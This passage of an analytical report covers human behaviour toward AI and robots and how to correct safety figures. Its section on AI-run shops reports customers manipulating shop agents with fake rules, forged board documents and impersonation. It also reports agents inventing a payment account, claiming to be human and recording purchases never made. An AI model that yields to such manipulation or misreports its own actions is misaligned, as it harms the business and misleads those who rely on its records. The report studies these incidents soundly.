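A third experiment found no sign that people cooperate less with AI once they can talk to it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played seven repeated games, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Players who knew they were facing AI cooperated in 49% of rounds without any chat, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. Players who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who did so with the AI, although the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games.

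This gap doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because GPT-5.2 also behaved differently from human partners. It opened by cooperating in at least 90% of games and rarely defected first. Players had up to 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 with a human, and the two groups played at different universities. No group played humans without chat, so it is unclear whether the 49% is lower than it would have been with a human partner.

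Retaliation may explain why people exploited GPT-5.2 so little. In this game, mutual cooperation earns each player 30 points a round, mutual defection earns each 17, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 37. A game lasts five rounds on average, so a player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner expects 5 × 30 = 150 points. A player who always defects against a partner that never retaliates expects 5 × 37 = 185. But if the partner defects in every round after the first defection, the player expects only 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. GPT-5.2 usually answered defection with defection, so players who exploited it usually gained only briefly.

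*When Trust Collides* (2025), a smaller experiment that also used repeated games, found that most measures of cooperation depended on whether players were told their partner was a human, a rule-based AI or a language model. Its 30 participants were too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi will probably never deal with that car again, and it cannot cut her off in return. Her situation is more like the games played once, in which people exploited AI, than the repeated games with GPT-5.2. A software agent that negotiates with the same supplier every month is closer to the repeated games, if it can respond to bad treatment.

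### Do the results apply outside the laboratory?

The stakes in these games were small. In Karpus and colleagues' American games, a point was worth 2 cents, and a player earned an extra 60 cents by exploiting a cooperative partner. The stakes were the same with human and AI partners, so they cannot by themselves explain why people treated the two differently. But people may stop exploiting AI when a mistake could injure them, and none of the games tested that. The games are better evidence that people are willing to exploit AI than of how often they would do so in traffic.

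Anonymous players also have no reputation to protect. Someone who behaves badly toward a company's AI might lose an account or appear on its cameras, which could restrain them. In the 50-round experiment, the label reduced cooperation even though players had to deal with their partner's response, but no one outside the game knew how they had behaved. Drivers are often nearly as anonymous to each other, so this objection is probably stronger for customer service than for traffic.

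The most serious objection is that exploiting an AI in a game may not hurt anyone. If players treat the AI's points as worthless, taking them is reasonable, and it is weak evidence of how people would treat a driverless taxi with a passenger inside. In some of the repeated games, Karpus and colleagues told players that the AI earned money for an institution, and players still exploited it in the trust game, though any loss fell on the institution rather than on a particular person.

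Dvorak and colleagues' experiment addresses this objection more directly, because a real participant received whatever ChatGPT earned. Each player earned 5 units if both cooperated, and a cooperator whose partner defected earned 1. ChatGPT always cooperated, and other players cooperated with it 49% of the time, so the person it played for would average 0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1 = 2.96 units. That is about 9% less than the 3.24 units they would average if other players had cooperated as often as they did with humans.

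People may still exploit AI less when a real person would be harmed. In Dvorak and colleagues' version of the trust game, second players returned 2.35 units on average when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them and 2.55 when a person had. That 8% reduction is far smaller than the drop from 75% to 34% in the American trust game, although the two games had different rules and players. If the presence of a human victim explains the difference, drivers should cut in more often in front of an empty robotaxi than in front of one with a visible passenger. Waymo could check this in its recordings, since its cars often drive empty.

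## Robots that people abuse and robots that people follow

Players in a laboratory game can make an AI lose points, but they can't kick it. Some people who meet robots in shopping malls or on sidewalks do kick them. Others hold doors open for robots they know nothing about, or follow a robot past a marked exit when a fire alarm goes off.

### Children and a patrolling robot

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) described how children treated a humanoid robot that patrolled a Japanese shopping mall. Some repeatedly blocked its path or insulted it, and sometimes kicked or punched it. The robot asked anyone in its way to step aside, which may have made blocking it more fun.

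The researchers built a statistical model to predict abuse from the length of the interaction, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 meters, a rough way to tell adults from children. Abuse was most likely when children stayed around the robot with no adults close by. The robot used this model and a simulation of how pedestrians move to predict abuse and leave before it began, usually by heading toward adults. In tests at the mall, this made abuse less common.

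That benefits the mall, but it is weak evidence of how children would treat the robot elsewhere. In an invented example, children abuse a robot once every 2 hours when no adult is near, and people abuse it once every 100 hours at all other times.

| Per 100 hours of patrol | No avoidance | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Hours among children with no adult near | 20 | 4 |
| Incidents during those hours | 10 | 2 |
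| Incidents during the other hours | 0.8 | about 1 |
| Total incidents | 10.8 | about 3 |

Incidents fall by nearly three quarters, although the children are no gentler. A school that bought the robot because of its rate of 3 could see up to 50 incidents per 100 hours, since the robot would have no quieter place to go. If the robot's job is to help or entertain children, avoidance also cuts the time it spends doing so to a fifth, which an incident count doesn't measure.

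Brščić and colleagues did not send a human guide on the same patrol. Children might pester a person in a costume too, so the study cannot show how much of the abuse happened because the robot was a machine.

### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

Delivery robots have to go where the customers are, so they can't avoid people in the same way. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) described a crowd pounding one in Los Angeles and a man in Miami trying to throw one off a bridge. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reported on a 78-year-old woman in Philadelphia who regularly stood in front of them. Blocking a delivery robot, like blocking a robotaxi with cones, may leave no damage to count.

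Researchers have done few field studies of robots on busy sidewalks, as *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) points out, so most available counts of abuse come from companies. Wilkins reports in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* that, according to the head of Kiwibot, about 1,600 (2%) of the company's first 80,000 deliveries in Berkeley involved vandalism. The head of Serve Robotics said that problems such as kicking, riding and graffiti arise in less than 1% of 100,000 trips, according to Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026).

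These figures don't show that people have become kinder to robots. One comes from a university campus several years ago and the other from a company working in several cities, and the two companies may have counted different things. Longer trips also give people more chances to interfere, so incidents per hour on the sidewalk would be a better measure. Neither company gave a rate for human couriers on the same routes.

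Police records would be an even worse basis for comparison. Serve calls the police only if a situation is dangerous. Starship, which operated delivery robots in the English city of Sheffield, told the police there when vandals spray-painted two of them. Daxbot, whose robots survey sidewalks, reported vandalism in Hollister, California, within days of deploying them, according to the Hollister Police Department's *Police Investigate Vandalized Robots* (2026). Starship's and Daxbot's robots could therefore appear in police records to be abused more than Serve's simply because their companies report it. Police may also not investigate the incidents they know about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that police in Philadelphia were not investigating two cases from spring 2026.

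Companies can also leave a city where people abuse their robots. Starship's robots left Sheffield after five months. The company acknowledged a "small number" of incidents but said it paused the service for commercial reasons, according to Retail Systems' *Starship Technologies ‘pulls delivery robots’ from Sheffield after 5 months*. Whatever the reason, leaving such a city can improve a company's average safety record, as can suspending service, which Waymo did during the Los Angeles protests.

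### Why people attack them

A robot's bad behavior may explain less of the abuse than one would expect. Lindsay Ouellette, a researcher at Temple University, ran experiments to find out what makes people kick a robot. A $100 reward influenced people more than a malfunction did, according to the local news site Billy Penn, and giving the robot humanlike features did not protect it.

If this holds on the street, a company could fix its robot's most annoying habits and still see many attacks, because the attackers have other motives. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement and captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI". It drew nearly 2.5 million views. The men may have been hostile to the machine, eager for an audience, or both.

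Some vandals may not care that their target is a robot. Donald Hantula, a psychologist who advised Ouellette, told Billy Penn that there is a baseline of vandalism whatever the target, and that delivery robots are just "the new cool thing on the block". In his view, much of the vandalism would otherwise have been directed at bus stops and street signs. Comparing the robots with rental scooters or unpowered carts on the same streets would help show how much of the damage to robots is a reaction to AI.

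### Passersby who hide a robot's failures

Most people don't attack delivery robots. In Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026), the heads of delivery robot companies said that most people ignore the robots and some help them. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) describes field research in which people in Estonia freed robots stuck in snow, and people in a US city either helped stuck robots or walked past them.

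Help from passersby can make a robot look more capable than it is. Suppose a robot gets stuck on 2% of its trips and passersby free it three times out of four. The company then has to send a worker on only 0.5% of trips. In a city where nobody helps, the same robot would need a worker four times as often.

Pedestrians also prevent collisions by moving. A Chicago resident told CBS News that when a robot came toward his group with its headlights on, "we instinctively got out of its way". People who use wheelchairs may not be able to move aside, and *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* warns that delivery robots can become obstacles. A low collision rate therefore depends partly on how easily people nearby can get out of the way. It also would not include someone who had to turn back because a robot blocked the path.

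### Following a robot away from the exit

In an emergency, people may follow a robot even if they have just seen it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each participant to a meeting room. It took an efficient route for half of them, but for the rest it first went into the wrong room and circled there.

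Once the participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave the way they had come in, through a marked doorway. All 26 followed the robot.

The group that had seen the robot fail had 13 people, so the true share who would follow it could be as low as about 75%, which is still a large majority. The researchers then tried other kinds of failure with a few more people, bringing the total to 42 volunteers, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants did not leave the way they had come in. Only errors during the emergency persuaded some people not to follow, as The Christian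 Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* explains.

That headline goes further than the experiment, which had no human guide to compare with the robot. People might well follow a stranger in a safety vest who had just got lost, especially through smoke. Participants may also have suspected the fire was fake, wanted to be polite, or thought following the robot was part of the study. Several said they followed it partly because of its lit-up sign, so the sign may have influenced them more than any belief about how well robots find exits.

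The same team had found the opposite in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, where people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to AFCEA, a defense and technology association. The researchers suggested that a robot may become an "authority figure" when people are under time pressure. If so, a calm demonstration would be a poor test of whether people will catch a robot's errors in a fire.

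Later work has mostly supported the finding that people follow evacuation robots too readily, though much of it comes from overlapping groups of researchers. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated building where the crowd went one way and the robot pointed another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024) still concluded that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't. Wagner worked on all three studies. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) describes the wider research as mixed, with some studies finding that a robot's performance changes how much people trust it and others finding that people quickly come to trust automated systems too much.

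### Letting a robot into a dormitory

A robot can get people's cooperation without an emergency. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. It asked people to let it in or, in some trials, to let it out. In other trials it carried a box of cookies, displayed the name of an invented company called Robot Grub and said it was making a delivery. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

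| Robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Let me out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Let me in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Let me in, with cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

People on their own were four times as likely to let the robot in when it had an obvious purpose. People in Philadelphia kicked over the same kind of machine that people at Harvard opened doors for. In one trial, a group let the plain robot in, and one person in the group kicked it.

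Booth and colleagues conclude that individuals were as likely to help the robot enter as leave, because the difference between the two rates (19% for entering and 40% for leaving) was not statistically significant. With so few trials, the study could easily have missed a large difference. If people are twice as willing to let a robot out as in, they may be paying more attention to security than the conclusion implies.

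In 15 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and in 13 of those (87%) they helped it anyway, compared with 51% of the other trials. Chance could explain the difference, and the interviews may also have contributed to it. Booth and colleagues describe asking people who had helped what concerns they had, and people who had refused why they refused. The first question is more likely to bring up a bomb. Still, it is worrying that in 13 trials people let through a robot they thought might be carrying a bomb.

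The study did not test whether people would let a human stranger through the same doors. For comparison, Booth and colleagues cite a test in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts (95%). The robot got into the dormitories in 37 of 61 trials (61%). Airports in 1999 were very different from dormitories, but these figures give no reason to think that people check robots less than they check humans. The dormitory trials do show that people often let an unknown robot in, which is a security problem whether or not people were deferring to the robot.

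The researchers also asked participants whether they thought the robot was acting on its own. Those who did were about as likely to help as those who thought a person was controlling it. This result is some evidence against a strong label effect, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. Novelty probably mattered too. One participant admitted that she let the robot in only so she could share a video of it.

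A dormitory's incident log would include none of this, because the robot stole nothing and hurt nobody in the 37 times it got in. According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, only one person stopped to consider whether it was authorized to enter. A robot carrying something dangerous would have had an equally clean record until its cargo was used.

### Errors that nobody catches

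When people check what a robot tells them, they catch some of its errors before anyone gets hurt. If e is the share of the robot's directions that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that people catch, the share of directions that lead to harm is

e × (1 − c)

Suppose 1% of a robot's directions are wrong and every uncaught error does harm. If people catch nine errors in ten, 0.1% of its directions lead to harm. If they catch only half, 0.5% do. The robot is equally accurate in both cases, but it does five times as much harm when people trust it more. It would have to cut its error rate to 0.2% to make up for the lost checking. (This leaves out the good directions that careful people would reject, which the first section's chatbot example included.)

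| Per 10,000 directions | People catch nine errors in ten | People catch half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong directions | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that people catch | 90 | 50 |
| Errors that do harm | 10 | 50 |

An operator who relied on complaints could wrongly conclude that the trusted robot is the better one. If people complain about every error they catch, the trusted robot gets 50 complaints and the other gets 90, even though the trusted robot does five times as much harm. The operator also loses early warnings, because the first sign of a fault is usually a complaint when people are careful but is as likely to be an injury when they aren't.

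Differences in how often people catch errors also distort comparisons between robots and humans. Suppose a human guide is wrong 3% of the time and people catch 90% of those errors. The guide then leads people into harm 0.3% of the time. A robot that is wrong only 1% of the time does more harm, at 0.5%, if people catch only half of its errors. A record of harm long enough to include many errors would then make the robot look less skilled than the human, although it gives better directions.

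A guide robot is more likely to look harmless when its record is short. One that errs in 1% of evacuations has about a 60% chance of getting through its first 50 without an error. Its record would then be perfect whether people would have caught nearly all of its mistakes or none. The robot in the main experiment by Robinette and colleagues would also have had a perfect record, because it pointed all 26 people toward a real exit. The researchers could learn what people would do about a dangerous error only by having the robot make one.

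A clean record is even less reassuring when one error affects many people at once. Suppose the 10,000 directions in the table come from 100 evacuations of 100 people each, and people catch half of the errors. If the robot makes a separate mistake for each person it misdirects, about 39 of the 100 evacuations will include at least one person harmed, and the operator will soon notice. If it instead sends everyone in one building the wrong way, 50 people are still harmed, but all in the same fire, and the robot makes no errors in the other 99 evacuations.

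## The shop run by Claude and the customers who tested it

A software agent that runs a shop leaves a fuller record than a guide robot, because it has accounts of its earnings and losses and a chat log of customers' requests. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The customers knew the shopkeeper was an AI and soon began trying to trick it. The shop lost money, but it is hard to tell how much it would have lost with ordinary customers.

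### A month in Anthropic's office

The first phase lasted about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler.

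Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions to make harmful substances, but employees talked it into providing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. After an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

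Tungsten cubes caused the shop's steepest loss. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others then asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It then bought a lot of them, which it was going to sell for less than it had paid.

Claudius also made mistakes that nobody seems to have provoked. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a refrigerator where employees could get it free. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The missed profit of up to $85 would not appear in the shop's books, but the cost of a bag of chips it gave away would. A count of recorded losses therefore gives too much weight to the mistakes customers talked Claudius into.

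### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a shop that had expanded to New York and London and by the end rarely had a loss-making week. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for its stock and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive.

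After Seymour Cash became the shop's chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. An analyst who counted only discounts would overstate the improvement, because some of the generosity had shifted to refunds and store credits. Anthropic concedes that the shop may have made money despite Seymour Cash's management.

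Anthropic acknowledges that employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which helped. An 80% fall in discounts could mean that Claudius granted a fifth as large a share of requests, that people asked a fifth as often, or that people asked half as often and succeeded at 40% of the earlier rate. Anthropic did not publish the number of requests, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall was due to the software.

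Some employees then tried other tricks. They tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and one persuaded Claudius that a colleague had won an election for chief executive. Another proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until a different employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

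When testing in its own offices slowed, Anthropic invited the Wall Street Journal to try the shop. Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, which To Vima republished, covers three weeks in late 2025. The first version used the same model as phase one. While only a handful of journalists were in its Slack channel, it followed its rules strictly.

After nearly 70 journalists joined, one exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it announced a giveaway that was supposed to last a day. Another cited a fake company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then the shop had lost more than $1,000.

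After a week, Anthropic switched to a version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. This version refused price cuts until a reporter produced forged board documents. Both agents accepted them, and everything became free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its working memory filled up with conversation. The number of customers could have had the same effect. If each customer had a 2% chance of talking the agent into making everything free, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 10% with 5 customers and about 76% with 70. One success also lowered the price for everyone, so the loss depended more on the most persistent journalist than on the typical one.

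The trial is weak evidence of how Anthropic's ordinary products would have performed. The head of the company's testing team told Stern that the model in the shop had fewer safeguards than the models Claude's users get.

### Separating the causes of loss

An agent can lose money through its own mistakes with ordinary customers, mistakes that people provoke for fun, and mistakes that a human shopkeeper would also make. Many of the incidents fit more than one of these explanations.

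| What happened | Who prompted it | Would a human shopkeeper have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius gave out a made-up payment account | Apparently nobody | Very unlikely |
| It sold metal cubes below cost | Customers started the craze as a joke, but Claudius failed to check the cost | Possibly, if careless |
| It handed out discount codes | Customers, some joking and some perhaps just wanting a bargain | Sometimes, to please colleagues |
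| It made everything free | Journalists who were testing it | Very unlikely |
| It nearly agreed to an illegal onion contract | An employee, perhaps as a test | Quite possibly |
| People reportedly took items without paying | The people who took them | A human who left the shop unattended would lose the same stock |

The discounts are the hardest to classify because an employee who wants cheaper chips and one who wants a funny story can send Claudius the same message. Either might also have tried to haggle with a human, but would probably have given up before sending 140 messages.

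Anthropic's reports include charts of the shop's finances and a selection of stories, but they don't list the cause of each loss. They show that all three causes existed, but not how much each one cost. The Slack messages and sales records would be better evidence, because an analyst could check whether anyone had pressed for a discount before Claudius offered it. Even those couldn't show how much a human shopkeeper would have lost, since Anthropic would have needed to have one serve the same customers.

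Public databases of AI incidents do even less to separate the causes. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) combines the office and newsroom trials into one entry, with losses of over $1,000. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* lists the newsroom trial as incident 1313. Someone who counted entries would give equal weight to a test that the companies had invited and a fraud against a real business.

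Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) provides the fullest published evidence on how often customers test such agents. The company had seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. On most days, people at each site tried several times to fool the agents or make them misbehave. Andon Labs welcomed this as free safety testing but conceded that it might make the results less realistic.

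Its examples also show that counting losses when an agent agrees to a deal can give a much larger figure than counting the money actually lost. One agent launched a promotion that priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It later canceled the orders, which it estimated would have cost about $493,000 to fill and brought in $40. At another site, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a human had to approve every purchase and no order went through.

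Customers sometimes prevented losses too. Andon Labs found that agents did better when its staff or well-meaning customers reminded them to make a profit. Like the passersby who free stuck delivery robots, these customers made the agents look more capable than they were.

### Later agents and the general public

In 2026, a newer agent resisted tricks better but still made ordinary mistakes. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. It refused to get them firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter claiming official approval. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, and ordered everything the night before the event.

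Those mistakes were partly connected to the testing. The agent was handling dozens of requests at once, some of them attempts to break it. Even when an agent refuses every illicit request, the requests can take up capacity and make its service worse for everyone else.

A co-founder of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg that after six months the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". He gave no figures, and he has an interest in the technology's success.

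Andon Labs has also opened businesses that anyone can walk into. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes Andon Market, a shop run by an agent called Luna. It opened on April 10 and had lost $13,000 by the time of the article later that month. Luna kept ordering candles, listed 1,000 toilet seat covers meant for the staff bathroom as merchandise, and muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. The article mentions no customers tricking Luna. A new shop paying $7,500 a month in rent might well have lost money at first under a human manager too.

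Luna gave a free sweatshirt to a customer who offered to make a YouTube video about the shop, according to RetailWire, but refused a reporter who tried the same approach to get a candle. Human shopkeepers also trade goods for publicity, so giving away the sweatshirt may not have been a mistake.

The agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm made ordering mistakes that nobody had tricked it into. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the company, as quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

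These reports suggest that poor judgment about stock and staff harms a public AI shop more than mischief does. The evidence is thin, because journalists choose the most amusing mistakes and an unpopular shop has few customers who could cheat it. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described Andon Market in its headline as having no customers.

### Did it matter that customers knew?

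No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had the same shop agent serve both customers who knew it was AI and customers who did not. Claudius once claimed to be human and promised to deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, but employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes. At Andon Market, shoppers knew that Luna was AI, but Luna did not begin its job interviews by saying so, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Comparing shoppers with applicants would not isolate the effect of knowing, because applicants have good reason to behave well toward whoever is hiring.

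The nearest controlled comparison is a bargaining game. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human.

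In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labeled human. Other players left the "AI" players out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from smaller payoffs in the deals that included them. The gap was similar when the researchers described the AI as acting on a person's behalf, which is closer to the position of a shop agent. It did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

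These players wanted money rather than a funny story, which makes them more like ordinary customers than Anthropic's employees were. In a shop, an 18% smaller share of the gains would be hard to notice. Suppose an item costs a shop $10 and a customer would pay up to $14. A human shopkeeper who got half of the $4 gain would charge $12. An agent that got 18% less would make $1.64 and charge $11.64, which is only 3% below the human's price. This is only an illustration, since most shops have fixed prices and the game involved no deception.

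Fixed prices may be why a large trial in ordinary online shops had much calmer results. In *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a developer tested its sales agent on 100 live websites, where the agent introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On the 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with the agent bought something or completed another target action, such as a booking, compared with 11.20% for the human staff. Returns, complaints and unsupported claims about products stayed within limits set in advance.

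A filter checked every price and discount against the site's data before customers saw it, so customers could not talk the agent into unauthorized discounts as Anthropic's employees had. The agent always disclosed that it was AI, so the trial cannot show whether the disclosure mattered. The comparison with human staff also leaves out anyone who decided not to chat because of the disclosure.

### Playful customers and profit-seeking ones

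Anthropic's employees and the journalists were unusually curious about AI and risked almost nothing. The companies wanted them to find weaknesses, and a successful trick made a good story. Customers at an ordinary shop would have less time and less desire to test the AI running it, so the office and newsroom trials probably overstate how much casual mischief such a shop would face.

The trials probably also understate fraud. A playful customer may be satisfied once the agent agrees to something absurd, and the newsroom returned the PlayStation. A fraudster needs the goods to arrive, prefers goods that are easy to resell, and has good reason to keep a successful trick secret and repeat it. Some employees tried schemes that would have been profitable, such as the gold bar scheme, but they worked for the company whose shop they were testing.

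Suppose half the customers in an office test a shop's agent for fun, and each of them costs the shop $10 on average. The shop loses $5 per customer. In a public shop with 10,000 customers, suppose only 1% do the same, which costs 10 cents per customer. If two of the 10,000 are fraudsters who each take $5,000, the total loss is $1.10 per customer, far less than the office trial suggested. If there are ten fraudsters, the loss is $5.10, slightly more than in the office, even though almost all the customers are honest. These numbers are invented, and an office trial cannot measure the most important one, the share of fraudsters.

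Anthropic's employees lost interest as the shop became a normal part of the office, so its results would have improved somewhat even with the same software. But fraudsters would keep using a trick that made money, and more of them would probably arrive as word spread. A company whose losses fell during a trial with friendly users could therefore see them rise again after opening to the public, unless it had also limited what the agent could give away.

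## How to measure the reaction and correct a safety figure

Many safety records, like Anthropic's figures on discounts in its shop, count outcomes but not the behavior that led to them. An evaluator can collect much of this missing information if she plans from the start to measure how people react.

### Choosing the question first

The right adjustment depends on whether the figure is meant to describe present harm, forecast future harm or compare the system's skill with a human's. The evaluator should write down the question, the planned adjustment and the cutoff for a dangerous encounter before seeing any results. Otherwise she could try several of each and keep whichever made the system look safest. Jenness and colleagues set their cutoff for a cut-in at 0.6 seconds so that fewer than 15% of lane entries would count, which gave them enough cases to analyze. An evaluator who cares mainly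 about crashes would choose a shorter gap and would need much more data.

### Finding out whether people can tell

A label can change people's behavior only if they notice and believe it. The evaluator should therefore ask people who met the AI system what they thought it was, and ask the same of people who met a human in the same role. If 80% of people say that a driverless car was driving itself, but 60% say the same of a car with a human driver, most of the 80% were probably guessing.

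Interviewers should begin with an open question, such as what people noticed about the car, because a question about AI can put the idea in their heads. Since interviewers can't stop drivers on a freeway as they can pedestrians, the evaluator could show other drivers short clips of the car filmed from the next lane, although people will probably look harder at a clip than they would at the car in traffic. She should also ask what people expect the system to do, since a driver who expects a car to yield may react very differently from one who doesn't.

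These answers help her interpret an experiment. Let r₁ be the share of people who think the labeled system is AI, r₀ the share who think so of the unlabeled one, and D the difference in behavior between the two groups. If the label works only by changing that belief, the effect on the people whose belief it changed is

D / (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose a label raises the rate of cut-ins from 12% to 13.5%, and the share of drivers who think the car is automated from 10% to 60%. Believing the car is automated then raises cut-ins by 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 percentage points among drivers whose belief the label changed. A regulator deciding whether to require this label needs the 1.5-point figure, while the 3-point figure is a better guide to what would happen if nearly everyone came to recognize the cars.

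The formula also shows that an experiment cannot measure the effect of a belief if r₁ − r₀ is close to zero. In the British campaign experiment described earlier, this difference was at most 0.02, so the result shows almost nothing about how believing that a chatbot is AI affects persuasion.

### Crossing the label with the conduct

The evaluator can start from the design Jenness and colleagues used, which varied the car's label and its behavior separately. The evaluator can then add the control that design lacked, an equally odd-looking car with a sign unrelated to AI. The table shows invented cut-in rates for such an experiment.

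| Appearance | Drives like a person | Drives like a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12% | 14% |
| Same equipment, "Survey vehicle" | 13% | 15% |
| Same equipment, "Self-driving" | 13% | 18% |

Here, an odd appearance adds 1 percentage point in either driving style. The "self-driving" label adds nothing more when the car drives like a person, but it adds 3 points when the car drives like a machine, perhaps because other drivers doubt the label until the car's driving confirms it. Testing only the human style would have made the label look harmless.

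The survey sign has to attract as much attention as the self-driving one. The evaluator can check this by counting long glances, as the Maryland team did. For a chatbot, a fair control would be an equally long notice in the same place about something else, such as how long the company keeps the conversation.

People who judge the results should not know which label was showing. Coders can work from video that shows the other drivers but not the label, with clips from all conditions mixed together. Sensors can measure gaps without a coder, but whoever decides which lane changes to discard should not know the label either.

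The test driver might also behave differently if she knew what the sign said. To prevent this, a computer could change an electronic sign at random during each trip without her knowledge. Every label would then appear in the same weather and traffic, which the Maryland team's blocks of trips could not ensure.

### How many lane changes are enough

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a rise in cut-ins from 12% of lane entries to 15%. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the number of lane entries she needs for each label is

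n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.12)² ≈ 2,030

Two labels need about 4,060 lane entries, and the three in the table need about 6,090. The Maryland car recorded 1,300 entries in 48 trips, about 27 per trip. At that rate, three labels would take about 225 trips.

That assumes each lane entry is independent. If the label stays the same throughout a trip, and cut-ins on the same trip tend to resemble each other, the evaluator needs to multiply the sample by

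1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of lane entries per trip and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 27 and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.52, and the three labels need about 340 trips. Changing the sign during trips would avoid most of this cost.

Smaller effects and rarer acts take much more data to detect. Detecting a rise from 12% to 13.5% takes about 7,750 lane entries per label. If the evaluator counts only very dangerous cut-ins, which might make up 1% of lane entries, detecting a rise to 1.25% takes about 27,900 per label, or more than 1,000 Maryland trips. Testing whether the label's effect depends on driving style takes roughly four times as many lane entries as testing for an average effect of the same size. One research car can't collect that much data in a reasonable time, but a commercial fleet could.

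### Reweighting the record

Once the evaluator knows how recognition changes the mix of encounters, she can correct the overall harm rate. She multiplies the harm rate observed in each type of encounter by that type's share of the target mix, rather than its observed share, and adds the results.

Suppose a driverless taxi service has had 20 million encounters, and 5% of them were close, compared with 10% of human drivers' encounters on the same roads.

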